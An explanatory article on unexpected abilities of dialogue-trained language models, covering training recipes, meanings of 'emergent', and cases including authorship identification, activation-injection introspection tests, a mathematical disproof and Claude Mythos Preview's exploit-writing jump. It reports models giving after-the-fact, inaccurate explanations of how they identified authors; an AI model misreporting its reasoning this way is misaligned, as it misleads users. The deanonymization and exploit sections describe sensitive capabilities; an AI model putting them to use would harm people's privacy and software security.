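# Unexpected Capabilities of Dialogue-Trained Language Models

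## What is a chat model trained to do, and when is one of its abilities unexpected?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that its developers have tuned to answer people in dialogue. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers choose the data, the reward and the training procedure, but they don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they test it to learn what it can do. Testing or use sometimes reveals an ability that the developers did not aim for, did not predict or had not noticed. Judging whether such an ability is unexpected takes some knowledge of what the training was for.

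Few developers publish in full what their chat models are trained to do. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate versions for a whole family of models. The table tracks the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons in writing before it answers.

| Stage | Amount | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | web pages 76%, scientific PDFs 14%, code 7%, mathematical web pages 3% |
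| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | code 20%, synthetic maths 19%, question-and-answer text 14%, worked reasoning 8%, instructions 6%, the rest web pages and PDFs |
| Long-document training | 50 billion tokens | long scientific PDFs mixed with midtraining text |
| Dialogue tuning, examples | 2.27 million examples | maths and science 42%, code 30%, precise instructions 16%, ordinary conversation 4% |
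| Dialogue tuning, preferences | 200,000 pairs of answers | a better and a worse answer to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | maths 29%, precise instructions 29%, code 22%, general chat 20% |

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model reads a huge body of text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces a number called the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

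L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the true token at position t, and N is the number of tokens. If a model gives three true tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 4, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next, not on how the model computes that probability. A model can give high probability to the digits after "37 + 48 =" because it has stored that sum or because it has some procedure for adding, and the loss is the same either way. The loss favours true or useful answers only to the extent that the text itself is true or useful.

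Base-model training takes most of the effort, and for Olmo 3 it used over 90% of the computing power. Its last phases included more than raw internet text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to midtraining to prepare the model for later training. By the time dialogue tuning began, the model had already been trained on billions of tokens of questions with answers.

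### Dialogue tuning

A pretrained model continues text, and a person who types a question may get back more questions. The classic remedy comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from the pretrained model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair of answers its loss is

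−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the answer that people preferred scores 2 and the other scores 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; a wider gap in the right direction would lower it. Finally the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to push the chat model towards answers that score highly. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the imitation stage, and a further term kept rewarding it for predicting pretraining text.

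*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common open recipe in which the imitation step uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on prompts paired with responses. The ratings instead reward answers that raters prefer. They don't specify why an answer is better, and they provide very little information about prompts unlike the ones in the set.

Preferences don't have to come from human raters. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model in the same family. Learning from the contrast between the answers worked better than imitating the good ones. A development version that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks fell to 64.5 after more imitation of the large model, but rose to 72.9 when it instead learned to prefer the large model's answers over the small one's.

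### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Since about 2024, many developers have added a training stage in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. In Olmo 3, a maths answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A program earns its reward by passing test cases, and small functions check whether a response follows instructions such as a required format. Only general chat still depends on another language model as a judge.

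*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows most clearly what this stage leaves open. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without the imitation step. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a simple layout, with the reasoning inside a pair of tags, but not on what the model wrote between them. The procedure samples 16 answers to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, and ignore the layout reward. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

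During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had set out to raise the score but had not taught the model to check its work.

### Why "trained only to answer questions" no longer fits

In 2022 the phrase roughly described the tuning. Everything InstructGPT learned after pretraining came from responses to prompts, judged by people. Even then, only about 15% of the prompts were for questions and answers in the strict sense, while 57% were for writing and brainstorming.

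Olmo 3 is tuned mostly on maths, science and code, which supply about 72% of its tuning examples. Ordinary conversation supplies about 4%, and general chat makes up a fifth of the reinforcement-learning prompts. Another version, Olmo 3 Instruct, is also trained on function calling, in which the model writes requests to outside software. Other open developers use similar methods. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models through their tuning, lists a reinforcement-learning stage for OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 as well. Olmo 3's exact shares are no guide to those of the strongest models, because it is small by 2026 standards and the companies behind those models publish no comparable breakdown. But a chat model that writes good programs in 2026 is very probably doing what its developers trained it to do.

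### Untargeted, abrupt and late-found abilities

People call an ability unexpected for at least three reasons, and the reasons come apart.

An *untargeted* ability is one that no part of training was designed to produce. InstructGPT provides a mild example. Over 96% of its tuning data was in English and very few of the instructions were about code, yet the model answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do such tasks, but it needed more careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues looked for these abilities and reported them in the paper that introduced the model, so the abilities were not a late discovery, and the paper did not describe any jump in them.

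An *abrupt* ability is absent in smaller or earlier models and appears over a short range of scale or training. An abrupt ability can still be planned. Midtraining added less than 2% to the number of tokens that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had been trained on, and its average maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. This was a steep rise rather than the appearance of a new ability, since the earlier score was well above zero. Ettinger and colleagues had tested 25 sources of maths data to achieve that improvement. R1-Zero also has a jump at training step 8,200, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at that step.

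A *late-found* ability is one that a model already had when its developers tested or released it, but that somebody noticed only afterwards. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) describes an example in PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. The researchers changed one detail of the prompt for translating out of English by writing each language's name in that language ("Français:" in place of "French:"). Averaged over 44 languages, translation quality rose by 14 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. The share of output in the correct language rose from 69% to 97%. The model's parameters had not changed. Google already knew that PaLM could translate, but how well it could do so was discovered only later.

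PaLM's developers had not deliberately included translation examples, so that case is untargeted as well as late-found. An ability could be purely late-found if a company trained a model on many programming languages, including COBOL, and meant it to learn them all, but tested only Python. If a bank discovered a year later that the model wrote excellent COBOL, the ability would surprise everyone outside the training team, and perhaps some people inside it, even though the company had planned it and it might have developed gradually.

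### Unexpected to whom?

Whether an ability is unexpected depends on what the observer knows. In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it supposedly had no training in. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said on air that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". A spokesperson for the broadcaster, CBS, later told The Daily Beast that the model was PaLM. According to BuzzFeed News, the researcher Margaret Mitchell, who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. AIwire (2023) reported that the linguist Emily Bender objected to the claim that the model could translate "all of" Bengali, asking how anyone would test that.

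Bengali made up only 0.026% of PaLM's training data, but that was roughly 200 million tokens out of 780 billion. A month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues published a search of the same data, which found more than 30 million pairs of sentences that translate each other, across 44 languages paired with English. Bengali was one of the 44, and every language had at least thousands of pairs. Someone who had read the data table had much less reason to be astonished than the broadcast's viewers did.

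Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, make this criticism of the whole literature. When researchers say that a model was not explicitly trained for something, they may mean either that the training data held no examples of it or that it held examples the developers didn't know about. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence for any ability of the first kind, and outsiders could not produce any for commercial models whose training data is secret. In the second case, they write, training becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". They give the example of ChatGPT's chess moves, which are plausible but often illegal, as one would expect from a model trained on the many game records online.

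The objection is sound, and it limits what "untargeted" can mean. An ability is untargeted if the developers didn't design the training to produce it, whether or not the data contained examples. R1-Zero's self-checking counts as untargeted in the reinforcement-learning stage because DeepSeek rewarded only answers and layout, even if the pretraining text was full of people catching their own mistakes. Outsiders can at least search the training data of open releases such as Olmo 3 for examples, though deciding which ones produced an ability is harder than finding them.

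### Two meanings of "emergent"

Much of the writing on unexpected abilities uses the word *emergent*, which has two easily confused meanings. Under the research definition, introduced in 2022, an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, two of the researchers who introduced this definition, give it in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022). A standard example is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% correct, compared with 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

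This definition is close to *abrupt* but differs in two ways. It concerns model size, so it excludes a jump during one model's training, like R1-Zero's. Taken literally, it also includes an ability that grew steadily from small models to large ones. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the researchers meant only abilities that arrive suddenly and that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. The definition does not address whether anyone wanted the ability or when anyone noticed it.

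The broader meaning of "emergent" is much older. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the term to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877. In their account, the physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that large systems have properties that studying their parts does not reveal, and John Hopfield applied the idea to neural networks in 1982. In this sense, as CSET explains, everything a neural network learns is emergent, because people design only its structure and training procedure. This usage is reasonable, but it covers English grammar as much as three-digit addition, so it cannot distinguish the surprising abilities from the rest.

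Krakauer and colleagues think the word "emergence" has lost its scientific content in AI research. In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence requires that a simpler description of the system becomes possible, one that predicts its behaviour without tracking every part, as fluid dynamics does for water without following each molecule. The change doesn't have to be sudden. On this view, a jump in a benchmark score is weak evidence of emergence until someone finds a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and report that most of the 137 abilities in the best-known catalogue have never been tested this way.

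## Which abilities have chat models shown that nobody trained them for?

People have reported many such abilities, from playing chess to finding flaws in software. For most of them, outsiders know little about the training or what the developers expected. Five cases are better documented. In all five, as far as the public evidence shows, developers did not train the model for the specific thing it did, but the amount of related training varied widely.

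### InstructGPT and instructions in other languages

The oldest and mildest case is InstructGPT's transfer from English instructions to other languages and to code. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The first is a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, the pretrained model InstructGPT was built on, replied with three more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The second is a short Python function with a question about the purpose of one of its lists. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list in plain English, though not quite correctly.

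The evidence that InstructGPT can follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code is thin. The researchers picked prompts to show these abilities, though they did not pick the outputs, and they never measured how often the abilities appeared. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. Still, the results suggest that the tuning mostly taught the model to carry out requests, including kinds that the training examples hardly covered.

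InstructGPT also generalized unevenly. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the tuning data held too few questions with false premises. But InstructGPT could follow instructions in French, which were also rare in the data, so rarity didn't reliably predict what would transfer. The researchers welcomed the transfer because people can't supervise a model on every task it will be given.

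### Coscientist and the chemistry laboratory

A year later, a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University got far more out of a chat model by putting software around it. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early example of a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as well as answer. Coscientist ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March with few details of its training. An ordinary chat instance of GPT-4 was given instructions that defined four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, looking up technical documentation and sending a program to laboratory equipment. The software returned the result of each command to GPT-4 as a user message.

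The hardest test involved two standard reactions for joining carbon-based molecules, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. The researchers supplied a liquid-handling robot, a plate of reagents and the goal. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, chose suitable reagents for each, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a function of the heating module, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist searched the documentation, corrected the program and ran it. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

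The chemistry GPT-4 learned in training accounts for only part of this. Boiko and colleagues asked several models how to make seven common compounds, and every model without web search got ibuprofen wrong. With search, GPT-4 got the top score in every trial for four of the seven and just passed on ibuprofen. It also wrote working code in a commercial laboratory's own programming language, which was new to it, after the system gave it the relevant documentation. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Still, the system needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light when it had to locate three dyes on a plate.

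Boiko's team titled its April 2023 preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023). The journal version dropped the word "emergent", and its title is easier to defend because OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 had already included an example from chemistry and Boiko's team built the tools for the purpose. ChemCrow, a parallel system, also used purpose-built tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to 18 tools designed by experts, and it planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Still, nobody seems to have trained GPT-4 to combine search, arithmetic, coding and error correction into a working experiment.

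The same feat would be weaker evidence today, because developers have since trained language models directly for chemistry. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* describes one, CataLM, which was pretrained and tuned on material about electrocatalysts.

### Recognising who wrote a text

In April 2026 the American journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word excerpt from an unpublished draft about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People*. She asked who had written it, and the model correctly named her. Piper routinely tests each new model on unpublished drafts. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Opus 4.7 was the first to get all the answers right.

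A column about political television is close to Piper's usual work, so the topic could have given her away. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* she describes moving further and further from it:

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column on political television, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a school pupil | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
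| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

It also seems unlikely that the app leaked her identity. Piper had switched memory off, put nothing about herself in her account and used incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and Piper got it too when she used the API, which lets programs use the model without the app.

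Opus 4.7 could not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it wrongly named Piper and another member of the channel. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their circle. The model's explanations of how it had recognised her were often, in her words, "absolute nonsense". For the film review, its explanation was that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts. She suspects the models produce such reasons after the fact.

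Other writers soon tried it. Megan McArdle, a columnist at The Washington Post, used her own unpublished work. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?*, she reports that to identify her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of an old romance novel, 1,132 words of a science-fiction novel and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) mentions that the journalist Tom Chivers also succeeded. His result is weaker evidence because his sample came from a book he published in 2019, which may have been in the model's training data.

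Patrick Stevens's *Claude knows who you are* describes a harder test, because Stevens is a very minor figure online. He gave Opus 4.7 a description of a jiu-jitsu move that he had written on 17 April 2026. The model reliably named him, even though it said it did not know who he was when he asked it directly. His prompt was far from neutral, because it told the model that it had previously identified him from his published writing. But when he sent the same prompt without the jiu-jitsu passage, the model did not name him.

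#### Two confounds and a failed repetition

Readers of The Argument raised two confounds, one of which was saved preferences. One reader could not reproduce Piper's result at first because the model kept guessing names such as Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias. Most of the guesses were writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, the model repeatedly named Piper. The preferences had influenced the model's guesses, but in this case they led to wrong answers. Incognito mode does not hide saved preferences from the model, so the API run is the best of Piper's controls.

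Another reader pointed out that Piper had played this guessing game with earlier models, so Opus 4.7 might have learned that anyone asking Claude to guess an author is quite likely to be Kelsey Piper. Its tendency to name her as the author of her friend's messages fits that explanation. The results for McArdle and Stevens fit it less well, since both first tried the test after Opus 4.7 was released.

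Stevens could not reproduce the result with Claude Opus 4.8, though he kept his prompts as close as he could to the old ones. Anthropic's new model refused much more often, and it never named him when it did guess. Another writer, whom Opus 4.7 still recognised, had to persuade Opus 4.8 over four rounds before it would guess, and its first 20 names were all wrong. However, Opus 4.8 had earlier recognised the same writer from 500 words. Perhaps Anthropic had trained the model to decline such requests, or a change in the training data had weakened the ability, or the model was worse at a range of tasks. A handful of private tests can't show which explanation is right.

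#### Controlled tests

A much larger study appeared in November 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, author, gave each model a single text and a plain request to name the writer. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The best of the five was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

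| Texts | What guards against a memorised answer | Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|---|
| 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | nobody ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names | 55% |
| 398 reviews that six researchers contributed | nobody had published the reviewers' names | 56% |
| Peer reviews in the *Nature* family of journals | published after 22 September 2026 | 78% |
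| New papers on language processing (any one author counts) | published after 22 September 2026 | 46% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments (username) | published after 22 September 2026 | 31% |

The percentages for the journal reviews and the papers exclude texts that a detector attributed to AI. On the ICML reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Test material in the training data is unlikely to explain these results. The ICML reviews were private, and only one researcher, who had helped run the conference, handled them. The public texts all appeared after Opus 5.5 was released, yet it named the users behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

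Fable 5.2 correctly named 26% of the 860 Reddit users at least once. That is more than 200 people, so the models can identify more than the few people known for running such tests.

Success depended mostly on how much a person had written in public. Fable 5.2 recognised 2% of comments by Reddit users with no activity in the forum over the previous year, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts. It recognised 4% of stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and every story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings there. Desai and colleagues also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 3, how familiar it was with a name. Fable 5.2 recognised none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 0, and 76% of those by reviewers it rated 3. Piper's friends without public writing would have been near the bottom of this scale.

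Fable 5.2 also named the author more often when the story was longer. It did so for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

The models use more than style to identify an author. For each of 34 recent papers, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked for two people who work on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and a direct question about authorship. In another test, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then correctly attributed about 15% of the researchers' private reviews, down from about 41%. For papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. The models apparently recognise a review's author largely by style and a paper's author largely by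 content.

People using the models to identify authors could often tell which answers to trust. When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Explanations are harder to judge, because a true statement about an author may not be what led the model to the name. In a check of four other models' explanations of ICML guesses, an automatic search found support for 96% of the factual claims it could assess, a better record than Piper's examples suggest.

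The study did not test Opus 4.8 on human authors, so its results don't explain why Stevens failed. They do show how much the way a model is accessed can matter. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the API. Whatever happened in Opus 4.8 did not persist in the later Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which both perform well.

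Models can also identify people by searching the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a model with web access summaries of what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had written, with direct identifiers removed. It correctly identified 226 of them, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who guard their anonymity. Unlike Piper's method, the system collected facts about a person's job, interests and history and looked for someone who matched, as a human investigator would. Lermen and colleagues built it for that purpose, so its success is better evidence that such detective work has become cheap than that models have an ability nobody intended.

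#### Was it untargeted?

Pretraining rewards a model for learning how individual authors write. Text on the web often comes with its author's name, and a model that can identify the author can predict the next word better. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, each on the works of one of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The same method supported R. P. Thompson as the author of a disputed book in the *Oz* series. These results show that ordinary next-token training captures an individual style, though the models never had to pick one name out of thousands.

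Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that the company also trained its models on purpose to identify anonymous writers, but this seems unlikely, since the ability has little commercial value and invites bad publicity. The ability is better described as discovered late than as sudden. Enthusiasts already called it "truesight", and Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists work from as far back as 2023 on inferring things about authors from their text. A related skill, telling whether a person or an AI supplied a text's wording and ideas, has improved over several generations. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 91% for the best models of late 2026. Because Piper kept repeating her test, she noticed when one model became good enough to name her every time.

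### Reporting on internal states

Piper's distrust of the models' explanations raises the wider question of whether a chat model can report anything accurate about its own processing. Asking the model does not settle this, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it can produce a convincing description that isn't based on its actual processing.

In October 2025 Anthropic published a way round this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known pattern into a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, and then tested whether the model could report it. To obtain a pattern for a word w, he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about w" and subtracted the average over other words:

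v(w) = a(w) − average of a(other words)

In an unrelated conversation, he then replaced one layer's activations h with h + α·v(w), where v(w) is the pattern and α is its strength. He told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

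Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through its layers. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of Anthropic's released models reported an injection in 100 trials. He also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

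The model still usually failed. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it denied any injection and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. When the prompt did not explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested success. Even when the model succeeded, Lindsey treats only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. Nothing in the experiment supports the model's further remarks about how the injection felt.

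A second experiment comes closer to ordinary use. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if the model had produced it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept "bread" into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the written conversation.

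#### Replications and where the ability arises

Several groups have since found the effect in models whose weights anyone can download. The most detailed study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), used Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's larger Qwen3. With the original prompt, both models detected some of the injections and gave no false alarms.

In this study, preference training meant to improve ordinary answers had the side effect of making a model better at telling whether someone had tampered with its activations. Base models fail the test; Gemma's claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. The researchers then followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through its published training stages. Its detection rate was 11.5 percentage points *below* its false-alarm rate after the imitation stage and 9.8 points above it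 after the preference stage. In further runs from the imitation stage, training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability, and swapping the better and worse answers made the model's discrimination worse than before. Removing any one topic from the answer pairs did not eliminate the effect, and each topic on its own produced it to some extent.

Ordinary tuning also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied the injection in its answers, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers contained a signal of it.

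#### How much is it introspection?

Critics accept much of the data but dispute the label. The yes/no test can be worthless in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the probability of "yes" about equally regardless of the question. On measures that avoid this bias, the ability appeared in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally grew with model size.

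Lindsey's control questions show that a bias towards "yes" does not explain the Claude results, but another objection applies to them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may detect that something is odd without any access to its own states as such. Models that pass the detection test cannot reliably distinguish an intervention on their activations from a matched change to their input text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that models notice an intervention far more reliably than they identify what it was.

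*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) responds with a stricter test. The text stays fixed, and the model must choose which of ten positions contains the injection, or answer "none", so a general push towards "yes" does not help it. The study also argues that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is inside the model, the model's report depends on it, and the report is more than the injected concept showing up in the model's output.

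Part of this dispute is about definitions. Lindsey's definition requires the model to form an internal representation *of* its state, and he says that his experiments give only indirect evidence for that. The narrower finding that some chat models can sometimes report a change in their own activations is secure. In the one family whose training stages are open, nobody designed the training to produce this ability. It was also found late, as Anthropic had released every version of Claude that performed well on the test before Lindsey published the results.

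### The unit distance conjecture

The last case reverses the usual pattern, because the developer was looking for the ability and mathematicians were surprised by what it produced. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully rescaled grid does better, with

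n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. A fixed exponent eventually exceeds a shrinking one, but here only when n is extremely large. If C were 1, log log n would have to exceed 71 before 0.014 became the larger term, which means more points than anyone could draw or a computer could search.

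The proof generalises Erdős's idea. His grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so can create many more differences of length one. It used results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for distances in a plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Noga Alon, a leading figure in the field, said he was surprised that the conjecture was false.

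OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model and says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, give it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies or aim it at this problem. That rules out a specialised proof system, but not extensive mathematical training, because OpenAI's announcement does not describe the training data or the rewards. Olmo 3's tuning drew heavily on mathematics, and a frontier reasoning model without similar training would be very unusual.

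OpenAI got the result by running the model on a collection of Erdős's problems to find out whether advanced models could contribute to research, and it described the progress as "not unexpected". Nobody had trained the model to find this particular proof, but the same is true of any new theorem by a trained mathematician. The training very probably did target the general skill of solving hard mathematical problems, and the surprise was how far that skill had advanced.

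## How did a general-purpose model become able to find and exploit software flaws?

Claude Mythos Preview, like OpenAI's mathematics model, is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally strong in one specialist field. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release it to the public, because the model was too good at breaking into software.

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that somebody could misuse, and then write an exploit, which is a working attack that uses it. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at the other, and much of the argument over Mythos is about which one improved.

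### The jump over Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It almost never succeeded at writing exploits on its own. A few weeks later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos did not have this weakness.

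The team compared the models directly in two tests. In the first, the models tried to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and that have all since been repaired. In the second, the models looked for ways to crash about 1,000 open-source projects, starting from roughly 7,000 points in the code. The team graded the worst crash from each point on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program.

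Outside researchers soon produced harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two of them. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

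| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects | crashes at the two lowest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects | full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | flaws, out of 41, that let the model run any code it liked | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | exploits of the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
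| The Last Ones | average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| The Last Ones | complete takeovers in 10 runs | 0 | 3 |

An attack works only if every step works, so a moderate improvement in the steps can look like a new ability. Mythos caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. On AISI's network, Mythos got six steps further on average, which was enough for the first complete takeovers by any model.

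Anthropic ran the Claude models in every row except the last two. ExploitBench's creators checked its results and transcripts, but Anthropic's crash test is internal and nobody outside the company can repeat it. AISI's figures are the most independent and show the smallest jump.

#### Flaws that nobody knew about

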